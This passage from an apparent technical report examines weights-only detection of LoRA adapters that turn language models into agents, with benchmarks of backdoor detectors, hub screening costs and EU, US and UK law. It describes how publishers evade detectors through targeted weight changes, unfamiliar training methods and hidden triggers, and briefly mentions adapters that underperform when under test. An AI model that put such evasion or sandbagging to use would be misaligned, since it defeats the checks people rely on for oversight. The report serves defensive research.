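The closest result may be *LatentSkill*'s comparison of eight adapters, five for household chores and three for search. After the first stage of training, the average similarity was 0.982 between adapters for the same domain and 0.910 between adapters for different domains. Both averages rose after the compiler was trained on agent sessions, which *LatentSkill* attributes partly to shared agent behaviour. But it doesn't compare these adapters with ones from a second round of ordinary training, so the extra training could equally explain the rise.

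A general-purpose language model could also read the weights. *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) tested language models that could analyse other networks with numerical tools but could not freely run them. On reading tasks, such as naming the environment in which a small network had trained, GPT-6.1-sol scored 0.93 out of 1. The models did badly at telling whether a network lacked a skill or had the skill but something was blocking it. Three Claude models scored about 0.5, no better than guessing, and GPT-6.1-sol scored 0.26. This task is similar to telling whether an adapter adds agency or brings out agency the model already had. None of the tasks described in the paper involves agent adapters.

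### The missing experiment

Testing an agency detector properly would take a new adapter population. All its adapters should have the same base model, and each subject should appear in four kinds of training:

| | Single answers | Whole tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | copy correct answers to questions about the game | copy an expert's next action throughout a game |
| RL | reward for a correct answer to the same questions | reward for finishing the game |

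Good questions for the single-answer data ask what a particular command does, or which objects in a room can open. They use the same rooms, objects and command words as the agent data, so the detector can't succeed by recognising household vocabulary or the format of the commands. Asking "What should you do next?" would turn the single-answer data into agent training, because agents also produce one action at a time.

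Training 25 adapters of each of the four kinds on each of six task families, such as household games, web shopping, search, customer service, file management and calendars, would produce 600 adapters. Rank, learning rate, training length and random seed should vary over the same ranges in all four kinds. RL updates will probably still be smaller, so researchers should repeat the analysis with all the updates scaled to the same size.

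The label should be the measured capability gain, because some adapters will not do what their training suggests. Zhang and Qi trained their adapters on single written answers, but a coding agent solved 65 of 210 tasks with them and 59 without. That difference could be luck, but a larger one would make such adapters positive. Training on tool use can also lower accuracy. Laskar, Fu and Bhushan TN (2026), in *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?*, compared imitation and RL on six sizes of Qwen3. After RL on one collection of tool-use examples, the four-billion-weight model's accuracy on a different collection fell from 76.6% to 41.4%. They scored individual tool calls, not finished tasks, but it would be odd to call that adapter agency-conferring just because its training data was about tools.

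To measure the gain, an evaluator could run every adapter on 100 new tasks from its own family. At a success rate of 50%, the standard error is 5 points. Counting gains of 20 points or more as positive and 5 or less as negative would leave three standard errors between the groups, and the evaluator could analyze the adapters in between separately. The base model needs testing only once per family, so the evaluator can run it on many more tasks. The base model should get the best prompt available, including worked examples, because the ALFWorld result shows how much the prompt can change the label.

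An evaluator can get several test cases from each trained adapter by also running it at half and one and a half times its normal strength. The success rates may differ greatly while the directions of the weight changes stay the same, so this would show whether the detector responds to the gain in success or only recognises the training data.

The most important test holds out a whole task family. The detector trains on 500 adapters from five families and scores the 100 adapters from the sixth, which cover all four kinds of training. Repeating this for each family gives six AUROCs. A second test should train the detector on imitation adapters and score RL ones, then do the reverse.

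High scores on these tests could still mean that the detector has learned to recognise whole-task training. To rule this out, researchers should check whether the detector's score rises with the measured gain among adapters with the same kind of training, such as the 150 that imitated whole tasks. They should also test how well the training settings or the size of the update predict the gain on their own.

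Running the model on even a few tasks is a strong baseline for a weights-only detector to beat. Suppose an agent adapter succeeds on 80% of tasks and a harmless one on 25%, close to the ALFWorld figures. An evaluator who runs five tasks and flags any adapter that completes at least three would catch 94% of the agent adapters and wrongly flag 10% of the harmless ones. This assumes the evaluator knows which tasks to try, and a weights-only detector might help with choosing them.

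Even a perfect result would leave some doubt about unfamiliar tasks, because the experiment has 600 adapters but only six task families. A detector that fails on almost four in ten new families could still succeed on all six.

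## How well detection holds up against publishers who try to avoid it

The experiment just outlined assumes that publishers don't try to avoid detection. Some would if a flag could get their adapter removed or put legal duties on them. Nobody seems to have tested detectors of agency against such evasion, so the evidence comes from detectors for backdoors and image subjects.

How well detection works depends on what the publisher does. Mathematics settles whether it still works when a publisher rewrites the file but leaves the weight update unchanged. Researchers have run experiments on small changes to the update and on unfamiliar training methods, but they have barely tested the hardest case, in which a publisher trains an adapter to evade a detector they know.

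### Rewriting the file without changing the update

A detector that uses only the product BA gives the same score to every pair of B and A with that product, apart from rounding errors. This follows mathematically, so it holds however skilled the publisher is.

A detector loses this protection if it compares B with A, as *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* does with the ratio of B's size to A's.

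The proof also doesn't cover anything else a publisher writes in the file. Lelle recommends reading an adapter's rank from its settings, but a publisher can misstate the rank there, so a hub should check it against the update.

### Small changes to the update

*PEFTGuard* (Sun, Cong and colleagues, 2024) introduced a backdoor detector and a benchmark called PADBench, which contains 13,300 harmless and backdoored adapters. The adapters cover several base models and were trained with LoRA or one of four LoRA variants. The triggers include rare words, fixed sentences, a particular sentence structure and a biblical writing style.

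PEFTGuard multiplies out the query and value updates in every layer and passes all the entries to a neural network. For Llama-2-7B, that is just over a billion numbers per adapter. It correctly classified at least 98% of test adapters that had the same kind of backdoor and training method as the adapters it learned from.

Sun and colleagues also tested the detector against a publisher who tries to evade it. They altered backdoored adapters that classify film reviews, and assumed that the publisher had a near copy of the detector, trained on the same adapters with the same settings. The table shows results for the strongest random noise and one of the four kinds of targeted change they tried.

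| Change to the adapters | Passed as harmless | Accuracy on ordinary reviews | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 97% | 100% |
| Strong random noise | 0% | 65% | 79% |
| Small targeted change | 16% | 97% | 98% |
| Medium targeted change | 65% | 97% | 79% |
| Large targeted change | 100% | 97% | 46% |

Targeted changes often got an adapter past the detector, but random noise never did, even when it badly damaged the adapter. Sun and colleagues conclude that publishers must give up a lot to avoid detection with targeted changes, because the changes degrade the adapter. Some of these changes did ruin ordinary accuracy, but the ones in the table barely affected it and weakened only the backdoor.

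A publisher who makes the medium change might evade the detector and still have a working backdoor. The detector still caught 35% of the adapters changed this way. Even if the backdoor worked every time in all of those, the 65% that passed would have an average success rate of about 68%.

Targeted changes move a detector's score much more than random ones because random changes mostly cancel out. Suppose the score is the sum of a million entries, and a publisher changes each entry by one unit. The score moves by a million if every change pushes it the same way, but typically by only about a thousand if the directions are random. PEFTGuard is more complicated than a sum, but random changes to its billion inputs probably cancel in a similar way. Surviving random noise, as the UK image detector also did, is therefore weak evidence that a detector can withstand an informed publisher.

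Weyl's inequality sets a minimum size for the change a publisher must make to evade a detector based on singular values. Adding a change whose largest singular value is *s* moves each singular value of the adapter's weight update by at most *s*. If a detector flags adapters whose largest singular value is above 4.5, and an adapter's is 5, the publisher needs a change whose largest singular value is at least 0.5 to bring it down to the threshold. The inequality doesn't show how much capability the publisher would lose by making that change.

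An adapter altered to avoid detection still makes the model an agent if enough of its capability gain survives. Errand, the invented adapter with a gain of 55 points, could lose more than half of it and still meet a 20-point threshold. But small errors compound over long tasks. An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time completes 50 steps without a mistake 36% of the time; at 96% per step, this falls to 13%. Avoiding detection may therefore reduce an agent's performance more than a backdoor's.

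### Unfamiliar backdoors and training methods

In *Z-PEFT*, Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues (2026) used PADBench to study backdoors that their detector had not seen in training. For each attention head, the detector computes 16 statistics of the singular values of each of the query update, the value update and their sum. It then applies logistic regression to these statistics, which number about 49,000 for a Llama-2-7B adapter.

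In the first test, Z-PEFT was trained on three kinds of backdoor in news-classification adapters and tested on a fourth. Its AUROC was between 0.91 and 0.99, depending on which kind was left out. PEFTGuard scored 0.80 to 0.88 in the same comparison, but its training was stopped after 24 hours. Sun and colleagues had reported 0.92 to 0.99 on the same four kinds for a version of PEFTGuard that averages three trained detectors, so it isn't clear that Z-PEFT is more accurate. Z-PEFT is much faster to train, taking about half an hour.

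The backdoor detector of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues made no errors on their own test adapters but averaged 0.47 on PADBench. Even when Pitzalis and colleagues trained and tested it on the same kind of backdoor, it scored only 0.41 to 0.64 on three of the four kinds, so unfamiliar backdoors don't explain the low average. The detector reads a single layer, and PADBench has only two of the four attention matrices it originally used.

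Pitzalis and colleagues then trained on a broader collection that covered several datasets, ranks and training methods. The table compares results when they left something out of training with results when they included it.

| Left out | AUROC when left out | AUROC when included |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-sentence trigger | 0.936 | 0.983 |
| Rare-word trigger | 0.941 | 0.999 |
| Sentence-structure trigger | 0.878 | 0.987 |
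| Biblical-style trigger | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| Toxic answers after a rare word (Alpaca) | 0.635 | 1.000 |
| AdaLoRA training method | 0.263 | 1.000 |

The paper's abstract also mentions unseen datasets, but these tests withhold only kinds of backdoor, ranks or training methods from the training set, never a whole dataset. Even the Alpaca backdoor, which had the worst result, shares its underlying dataset with a backdoor that was in the training set.

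The detector's worst result was an AUROC of 0.263 on AdaLoRA, a LoRA variant that adjusts the rank of each update during training. At that score, it ranked most pairs in the wrong order. PEFTGuard did even worse when Sun and colleagues trained it only on plain LoRA adapters. Its AUROC on AdaLoRA was 0.000, as in Paul's test on steering adapters, and its accuracy was exactly 50%, which is consistent with it giving every adapter the same label.

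Both detectors worked almost perfectly on three other LoRA variants they hadn't trained on, so it would have been hard to predict that AdaLoRA would cause trouble. AdaLoRA is an ordinary published method that people use for good reasons, so a publisher could mislead a detector with a new training method without meaning to.

### Training against a known detector

A publisher who knows the detector could train an adapter from the start to evade it. This is a harder test than the one by Sun and colleagues, who only altered finished adapters. Their altered adapters had to stay close to the originals, but an adapter trained from the start to evade detection could be quite different and still have the same capability.

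There is almost no evidence on how well detectors work against publishers who try to avoid them. Pitzalis and colleagues say they didn't test this. In *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026), Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues left adaptive publishers to future work. Lelle assumed a publisher who picks one trigger and doesn't respond to the detector. Africa and colleagues found two moderately effective ways to avoid their image detector but withheld the details, so outsiders can't tell which of these cases the two methods belong to.

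Detectors that use only singular values may be vulnerable to evasion. An update and its exact opposite have the same singular values, so harmless-looking singular values can't prove that an adapter is harmless. Only an experiment can show whether training can find an update that has such values and also makes the model an agent, and the result might differ between detectors.

### Whether a capability gain must leave a trace

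The best argument for optimism about detection is that a publisher can't remove whatever causes a capability gain and still keep the gain. If the base model, harness and tasks are fixed, the update is the only difference between a model that finishes 25% of its tasks and one that finishes 80%, so something in the update must cause the improvement.

Both harmless and agency-conferring adapters work through their weight updates, so a detector has to find a property that agency-conferring updates share and harmless ones lack. It can learn this property only from the adapters it was trained on.

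A detector can miss a trace in an adapter's weights if it has not trained on similar adapters. Both detectors separated backdoored from clean AdaLoRA adapters almost perfectly after training on some AdaLoRA examples, so the weights did contain a trace of the backdoor. Without those examples, they mostly ranked clean adapters as more suspicious than backdoored ones. The traces of agent training may vary just as much, since the two household-game updates that Xu and colleagues compared had almost perpendicular output directions.

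### Backdoors that no feasible test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a trainer can backdoor certain simple classifiers so that no feasible computation can detect the backdoor, even with full access to the weights.

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extended this kind of result from networks with one hidden layer to a class of deep ones. The first layer must consist of fixed random numbers, and the later layers must not stretch or shrink distances too much. The trainer chooses the random numbers so as to know a secret change that can be added to any input with little effect on the output. Honest and backdoored networks have nearly the same statistical distribution, so even unlimited computing power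 would hardly help to tell them apart. Neither result applies directly to an adapter, because an adapter is a trained change to an existing language model.

A more basic reason these results don't carry over to agency is that agency shows in ordinary use, whereas an undetectable backdoor has to leave ordinary behaviour alone. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that the inputs that activate such a backdoor must be vanishingly rare in ordinary data. If an adapter raises success from 25% to 80%, anyone with the weights can see the difference by running the model on a few tasks. This test is feasible, so the gain isn't undetectable in the theorem's sense. But the test requires running the model, so a detector that only reads the weights could still miss the gain.

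The theorem is more relevant if a publisher hides the agency behind a trigger. A publisher who wants many people to use the adapter has to tell them the trigger, and the hub may then learn it too. A publisher who shares the adapter with only a few associates can keep the trigger secret.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) covers backdoors that come only from the labels of poisoned training examples. If training can teach a model to recognise the trigger, the same training can teach a defender's model to recognise it, given as many labeled examples. In Kaneko's experiments on four language models with seven to nine billion weights, a rule that was easy to install was also easy to reconstruct, while training failed to install a rule designed to be cryptographically hard. These results don't show whether a defender can tell that an adapter has a backdoor, and a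 hub usually has no examples of the trigger from which to reconstruct the rule.

### What a defender can do, and what it costs

A hub could keep its detector and training adapters private. In the test by Sun and colleagues, the publisher had the same training data and settings as the defender. A publisher who had to guess both would probably do worse, though Sun and colleagues didn't measure how much worse. But secrecy would keep outside researchers from checking the detector for errors and make it harder for publishers to challenge a wrong flag. It would also become less effective over time, since publishers learn a little about the detector from every verdict they see.

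Retraining a detector works well once the hub has examples of the new kind of adapter. Adding AdaLoRA adapters to the training set raised Z-PEFT's AUROC on them from 0.263 to 1.000, and PEFTGuard reached 97% accuracy on one kind of backdoor with only 100 training adapters. The main expense in retraining a detector for agents would be labeling the examples. At the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's average of $1.84 a trial, testing 100 adapters on 100 tasks each would cost $18,400 for each combination of new method and base model.

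Somebody also has to find the first examples of a new method before the hub can retrain its detector. A detector that covers everything can lose accuracy on particular cases. When Pitzalis and colleagues trained a detector only on one family of backdoored adapters, at ranks other than 256, its AUROC at rank 256 was above 0.999. When they trained on the broader collection, it was 0.887.

Combining several kinds of evidence helps if they fail on different adapters. Suppose a weights check and an activation check each miss 20% of agents. If their misses are independent, only 4% of agents get past both, but if they miss the same agents, 20% still do. Combining checks can also add false positives: if each check wrongly flags 1% of non-agent adapters, flagging every adapter that either one flags could nearly double that rate.

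In Paul's study, the weight-based and activation-based methods both identified the training objective perfectly, so there were no errors to compare. Paul argues, plausibly, that the two methods are unlikely to miss the same cases because weights and activations have such different geometry. Lelle's weight statistic and behavioural test missed different adapters on the smaller Qwen model, but on the larger one the weight statistic added nothing to the behavioural test. A publisher who tried to avoid both checks at once would also make them more likely to miss the same adapters.

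A hub could also check the training. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss cryptographic proofs that a trainer followed an agreed procedure. With such a proof, a hub could verify which method and data a publisher used, which it otherwise can't do. But producing the proof takes considerably more work than the training itself, and the hub would still have to find out whether the training had made the model an agent.

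Running suspicious adapters is the hardest check to evade, because an adapter that fails fair tests of agency usually isn't much use as an agent. The exceptions are adapters with a hidden trigger and those that make the model perform badly when it appears to be under test. Running also takes the most computation per adapter, whereas Lelle's weight statistic takes less than a second on an ordinary processor.

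A hub that runs only the adapters its detector flags will never run the ones that avoid detection, so it would also need to test a random sample of unflagged adapters. Testing 2,000 adapters on five tasks each would cost about $18,400 at the same price per trial. The hub could use the results to estimate how many agents its detector misses, and would get some of the examples it needs to retrain the detector.

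## Using a weights-only flag at a hub or in regulation

Nobody seems to have published a weights-only detector for agency, so the error rates of such a detector are unknown. But we can work out how accurate one would have to be before a hub or regulator could reasonably act on its flags. That depends on how rare adapters that make a model an agent are, and on what a flag leads to.

### How many flags would be right

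Suppose a hub holds 100,000 adapters, 1,000 of which make a model an agent, and the detector catches 95% of those. It then correctly flags 950 and misses 50. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it also flags 990 of the other 99,000 adapters, so slightly under half of its flags are correct. At 0.1%, it wrongly flags 99, and about 91% of its flags are correct.

In general, if a share π of adapters confers agency, the detector catches a share t of them and the false-positive rate is f, then the share of flags that are right is

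πt / (πt + (1 − π)f).

The rarity of agency-conferring adapters matters as much as the quality of the detector. The table holds the detection rate at 95% and the false-positive rate at 1%, and varies only the number of these adapters.

| Agency-conferring adapters per 100,000 | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | 999 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 990 | 49% |
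| 10,000 | 9,500 | 900 | 91% |

A hub won't know what share of its adapters confer agency, so it won't know which row applies. It could estimate this share from the number of flags. In the middle row the detector flags 1.94% of all adapters, which, assuming a false-positive rate of 1%, implies that (1.94 − 1)/(95 − 1) = 1% of them confer agency. But the same number of flags would imply about 1.5% if the true false-positive rate were 0.5%, and about 0.5% if it were 1.5%. Running a random sample of adapters on agent tasks would give a more trustworthy estimate.

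Many publishers of agent adapters state that purpose in the description, which leaves the detector with fewer agent adapters to find but just as many false flags. Suppose publishers do this for 900 of the 1,000 agent adapters. The hub can label those without reading any weights and needs the detector only for the other 100. The detector catches 95 of them but still produces 990 false flags, so only about 9% of its flags on unlabeled adapters are correct.

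A high AUROC doesn't guarantee a low enough false-positive rate. Suppose the scores of harmless and agency-conferring adapters follow two bell curves of equal width. With an AUROC of 0.99, a threshold that catches 95% of the agency-conferring adapters also flags 5% of the harmless ones, or 4,950 adapters. Catching the same 95% with a false-positive rate of 1% would require an AUROC of about 0.9975, and a rate of 0.1% would require about 0.9996. Real scores won't fit these curves exactly, but most reported AUROCs on unfamiliar adapters are well below these figures.

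### What a test without errors can establish

Suppose a detector flags none of n harmless test adapters. If its true false-positive rate is f, the probability of that result is (1 − f)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper limit on f, about 3/n, is the value at which this probability falls to 5%.

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues tested their backdoor detectors on 50 harmless adapters for each base model and saw no errors. The limit for 50 adapters is 5.8%, so an agency detector with the same record could still wrongly flag nearly 5,800 of the hub's 99,000 harmless adapters. If it did, only one flag in seven would be right. For the 627 unrelated adapters in the UK image study, the limit is about 0.5%, which would mean around 470 false flags, and two flags in three would be right.

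Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 harmless adapters without a single error, or about 4,700 with one error.

These limits also assume that the test adapters are a random sample of what people upload. Three thousand adapters trained on the same eight datasets would satisfy the formula, but a hub would still be nearly as uncertain as before about adapters trained on a ninth.

### What hubs scan for now

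Hubs already scan uploads automatically, but they look for attacks on the person who downloads them. Jiang (2025), writing for the security company Socket, reported over 2 million models on Hugging Face, not all of them adapters. In July 2026 the menu of Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* listed scans for malware, pickle files and secrets (such as passwords left in a file by accident), along with scanners from the outside companies Protect AI and JFrog.

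Pickle is the default format for weights in PyTorch, a library for training models. Loading a pickle file can run code hidden inside it, so the hub displays the outside code each file calls, and Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* advises people to load models from publishers they trust. Protect AI's scanner looks for similar exploits in pickle and other formats. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page on JFrog says the scanner detects "malicious behavior" in models, meaning the behaviour of code in the file. The page also says that code inside model weights is not always malicious, and that JFrog built its scanner to reduce false positives.

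None of the listed scans seems to check what a model does when it works as its publisher intended. An adapter stored in a format that holds only numbers could turn a model into a capable agent and pass every scan.

A hub could check an adapter's weights during its existing malware scan, since reading them can take less than a second. According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, its hub scans every file whenever the publisher saves a change, which can take a few minutes. If a file looks unsafe, the hub warns users and advises the owner to remove it. The response to a flagged adapter would have to be different because, unlike malware, an adapter that makes a model an agent is often exactly what the person downloading it wants.

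### A screening procedure

A hub could use the weights to decide which adapters to run, in five steps:

1. Identify the base model and the rank. The file shows the rank, but two models of the same design have matrices of the same size, so the hub also needs the publisher's statement of the base model. If nobody has tested the detector on that combination, the result should be "not screened" rather than "harmless".
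2. Check the description. If it presents the adapter as an agent, the hub can label it and move on. Descriptions are often incomplete, so silence shows nothing.
3. Read the weights with a detector for that base model, and apply the threshold for that rank.
4. Run the flagged adapters on agent tasks, alongside the base model with the same software and the best prompt available. Run a random sample of unflagged adapters too.
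5. Have a person review the results, send them to the publisher and allow an appeal.

The table shows how the detector and a 20-task test classify the 100,000 adapters. It excludes the random sample. An adapter counts as an agent if it completes at least 11 tasks. As in the earlier example, agency-conferring adapters succeed on 80% of tasks and harmless ones on 25%.

| Stage | Agency-conferring adapters left | Harmless adapters left | Cost of the stage |
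|---|---|---|---|
| Upload | 1,000 | 99,000 | none |
| Flagged from weights | 950 | 990 | at most 28 processor-hours |
| Completed at least 11 of 20 tasks | 948 | 4 | about $71,000 |

The processor time is based on up to a second per adapter, in line with Lelle's weight statistic. The dollar figure is based on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's average of $1.84 a trial, though trials with small base models should cost less. Running all 100,000 adapters on 20 tasks would cost $3.68 million at that price. The detector therefore saves about 98% of the testing cost even though half its flags are wrong, which is probably the best argument for using one.

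Real adapters won't split neatly into 80% and 25%. Reliably detecting a 20-point gain takes closer to 100 tasks, which would raise the cost of testing the flagged adapters to about $357,000. Neither cost estimate includes building the test environments or paying the reviewers. The hub also has to choose tasks that suit each adapter, because a calendar agent could fail 20 household games and be passed as harmless.

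A publisher could have good grounds for an appeal even when the test is accurate. The household-game adapter in *From LoRA to Language* would pass a 20-point threshold when compared with the base model given a plain prompt, but not when the base model's prompt included worked examples. Its publisher could fairly object that the second comparison is the right one. Reviewers can settle this only if the hub records the prompt, the tasks and the harness. Appeals will also give a skewed picture of the detector's errors, because publishers have a reason to report wrongly flagged adapters but not missed agents.

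### A cheaper test that runs the model

Twenty agent tasks can take hundreds of model calls. It would take much less compute to ask the adapted model single questions and compare its answers with those of adapters whose labels are known. *Black-box model classification under the discriminative factorization* (Helm, Ohata and Priebe, 2026) studies how to choose such questions.

Researchers trained 100 rank-8 adapters for a 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model on questions and answers from the website Yahoo Answers. Between 10% and 100% of the training examples were about politics for half the adapters, and none were for the other half. The task was to tell the two groups apart using only the adapted models' answers.

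The language model answers the same questions with each adapter, and a separate network converts each answer into 768 numbers, so that similar answers get similar numbers. The distance between two adapters depends on how much their answers differ across all the questions. A standard method then places the adapters as points in an eight-dimensional space that roughly preserves these distances, and a random forest learns to separate the two groups.

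| Questions about politics | Accuracy on new adapters |
|---|---|
| 1 | 70% |
| 5 | 78% |
| 10 | 80% |
| 25 | 86% |
| 50 | 88% |
| 100 | 88% |

Guessing would be right half the time. Trivia questions on unrelated subjects did worse than questions about politics, but still better than guessing.

Helm and colleagues also prove a limit on how often a random set of questions fails. In the simplest case, the adapters differ in one relevant way, and a share ρ of the questions reveals nothing about it. The chance that all m questions are useless is then ρᵐ. They estimated ρ at 0.48 for the politics task, so five random questions would all be useless about 2.5% of the time. Having at least one useful question makes it possible to do better than guessing, but doesn't guarantee it. Having too few labeled adapters adds a separate error that more questions can't reduce.

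An auditor may not know which questions are informative. Helm and colleagues find them by measuring how differently the adapters answer each question and keeping the questions on which the differences follow the strongest shared pattern. On all three of their tasks, these questions did at least as well as random ones, though questions chosen by someone who knew the topic did better. With 100 questions, accuracy on the other two tasks reached 96% for detecting a hidden instruction that biased a model's advice and 100% for detecting access to restricted company documents.

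Each answer had at most 128 tokens, so 100 questions produce at most 12,800 tokens per adapter, or about 25 million for the 1,940 flagged adapters. Asking the questions doesn't require maintaining a browser or simulated household.

The politics experiment detected a topic in the training data, not an ability. A version for agency might describe situations from the middle of a task and ask for the next action. It would quickly detect that an adapter had learned a command format, so it would probably misclassify Syntax, the invented adapter that only repairs formatting, as one that chooses better actions. It also couldn't show whether a model recovers from a mistake at step 30.

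An accuracy of 88% is too low to screen a whole hub. If the test were wrong about 12% of harmless adapters, it would flag 11,880 of them. If it were also wrong about 12% of agents, using it to clear adapters that had already been flagged would cut the false flags from 990 to about 119, but would also clear 114 of the 950 flagged agents. A hub could more safely use the results to decide which flagged adapters to test first.

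### Labelling, gating and removal

The mildest response to a flag is a label, which leaves the adapter available and adds a notice to its page. Gating requires people to do something before downloading the adapter, such as giving their name or accepting conditions. A hub can also remove the file.

A label does little if any harm to the publisher of an openly advertised agent, and may even attract users. Wrongly labelling an adapter for cookery advice does more harm, particularly if some companies refuse to install anything marked as an agent. Careful wording can limit that harm. Before testing, a notice could state that the weights resemble those of known agent adapters and that nobody has run this one. After testing, it could report that the adapter raises success on household tasks from 25% to 80% with a named base model and harness. The second notice is useful to everyone, including people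 who want an agent.

Gating burdens every downloader, and it helps only if the hub would turn some of them away or has a use for a record of who downloaded the adapter. A hub seems to have little reason to turn anyone away from a household-game adapter. The case for gating is stronger for an agent trained to find and exploit software flaws, but that case depends on what the agent does. Gating also does little once one approved person shares the file elsewhere.

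Even a perfect agency detector would be a poor basis for removing adapters, because most of the 950 it correctly flagged would probably be lawful tools. An adapter whose measured effect contradicts its description is more worrying. If tests show that a supposed translation adapter makes a model a competent agent, the hub could ask the publisher to correct the description, and remove the file if the publisher refuses.

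### What European rules ask of people who modify models

The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, meaning those who develop such models and put them on the EU market. These include documenting how the model was made. Providers of the most capable models must also assess serious risks.

Someone who fine-tunes another company's model rarely becomes a provider. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines, this happens only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. According to the law firm Freshfields, if the modifier doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the limit is a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with "systemic risk" and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models.

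Training an adapter takes far less compute than this. If the 1,477 games that trained the household-game adapter contain 10 million tokens, training a seven-billion-weight model on them takes about 6 × 7 × 10⁹ × 10⁷ ≈ 4 × 10¹⁷ operations, at roughly six operations per weight per token. The lower of the two fallback limits is about 80,000 times that, yet the adapter more than tripled the model's success rate.

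The rule may leave a little room to cover adapters that turn a chat model into an agent. Its underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) describes this as a case-by-case judgement. Such an adapter arguably does change the model's capabilities. But the Commission presents the compute limit as the specific condition and expects most fine-tuning to fall below it. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

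Even a modifier who did count as a provider would only have to document the modification, including the new training data. That documentation would be valuable to a hub, which usually has only the publisher's word about the training data.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 also relies on computing power. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and counts later fine-tuning towards the total. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) points out that under New York's nearly identical wording, fine-tuning could push a model over the threshold even if its original training had not.

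Publishing a small adapter still doesn't make someone responsible for a frontier model. Both laws put their duties on a "frontier developer", and a person becomes one only by using, or intending to use, that much computing power on the model themselves. The computing power used on the household-game adapter would fall short by a factor of more than 200 million.

The laws could apply to a small adapter if the frontier developer published it. A developer must publish a transparency report before releasing a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model, a phrase that sets no minimum file size. Large developers must also explain how they decide when a modification is substantial. A developer that released a chat model and later added an official adapter for agents would have to consider whether the adapter required a new report.

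An adapter made by someone else might also matter indirectly, because large developers must assess catastrophic risks from their models, including serious crimes and cyberattacks that a model commits without meaningful human oversight. Both laws count making a model available for modification as releasing it. A careful developer of an open frontier model would therefore consider what cheap adapters could make the model do, though neither law explicitly requires this.

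New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amending text, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), exempts accredited New York universities doing academic research and allows penalties of up to $1 million for a large developer's first violation. The act poses little risk to hubs because, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), companies that only host other people's models, or build applications on them, are not frontier developers.

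California has to review its definitions every year. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, the review must consider, among other things, whether outsiders can verify who is covered. Under the Act, it must also consider whether people can tell before training a model that the law will apply to them. These aims conflict, since a publisher can estimate computing power in advance but outsiders can't easily check it afterwards. Anyone with the file and the detector can check a weights-only score, but only once the adapter exists, so a publisher can't know it before training.

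### UK law on image models

The new UK offence on generators of child sexual abuse images, in the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, covers any "thing" made or adapted for that purpose, including information in electronic form, so a one-megabyte adapter would qualify as easily as a complete model. The government's factsheet says the offence targets people who optimise models for this purpose, not AI developers in general. The offence was not yet in force in the August 2026 copy of the Act. Related UK offences cover tools that make fake intimate images, and the Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gives the police guidance on them.

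The Act protects an internet service that stores such a file for a user, provided the service didn't know what the file was and removes it promptly once it knows. A separate defence covers people who possess or supply the file, but they must show that they had no cause even to suspect what it was. A flag that is right half the time probably doesn't amount to knowledge, but it could well be cause to suspect, so a company that kept a downloaded adapter after a hub's warning might lose that defence.

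According to the UK government's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum* (November 2025), the power to permit testing would let ministers attach conditions, charge fees and create an offence for breaking the conditions. Hubs don't need this permission to run suspected agents.

The UK offence can cover a small file because it depends on what the file is for, but it has nothing to do with agency. None of the EU, California or New York rules treats a small adapter differently because it makes a model an agent. A law that did would need a definition based on purpose or measured capability. The closest proposal is Aguirre's, which would count systems that someone can easily make autonomous.

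### Error rates for a warning, a test or a ban

If acting on a wrong flag is k times as bad as failing to respond to a real agent, a hub should act only when more than k/(k + 1) of the flags are right. If the two errors are equally bad (k = 1), more than half of the flags must be right.

The table applies this to the hub with 1,000 agency-conferring adapters in 100,000 and a 95% detection rate. The values of k are judgements, and others would choose differently.

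| Response to a flag | k | Flags that must be right | Highest acceptable false-positive rate | Harmless test adapters needed, with no errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | ¼ | 20% | 3.8% | 77 |
| Request for testing | 1 | 50% | 0.96% | 311 |
| Ban | 99 | 99% | 0.0097% | about 31,000 |

If only 100 adapters in 100,000 conferred agency, the acceptable rates would be about ten times lower.

A detector accurate enough to justify a warning seems achievable, as does one accurate enough to justify a request for testing, if it still works on adapters trained with unfamiliar methods. The 600-adapter experiment outlined earlier might include about 300 harmless adapters. If the detector flagged none of them, the upper limit on its false-positive rate would be about 1%, at least for familiar kinds of task. That is close to the rate the table requires for a request for testing.

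Banning adapters based on their weights alone looks impractical. Measuring the effects of 31,000 adapters on 100 tasks each would cost about $5.7 million at the leaderboard's price, and the result would apply only to the kinds of adapter in the sample. Running each flagged adapter would be far easier. In the earlier example, running them on 20 tasks raised the share of correct flags from 49% to over 99% and cost about $37 per adapter. A regulator that wanted to ban some agents would have little reason to ban one without running it first.

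It would be fairer for the hub or the regulator to run the first test itself than to ask the publisher to arrange it. A large company can easily afford $37, but a hobbyist who has to arrange the tests may take the adapter down instead. At a 1% false-positive rate, about half the people asked to arrange tests would have published something harmless.

### Files that never pass through a hub

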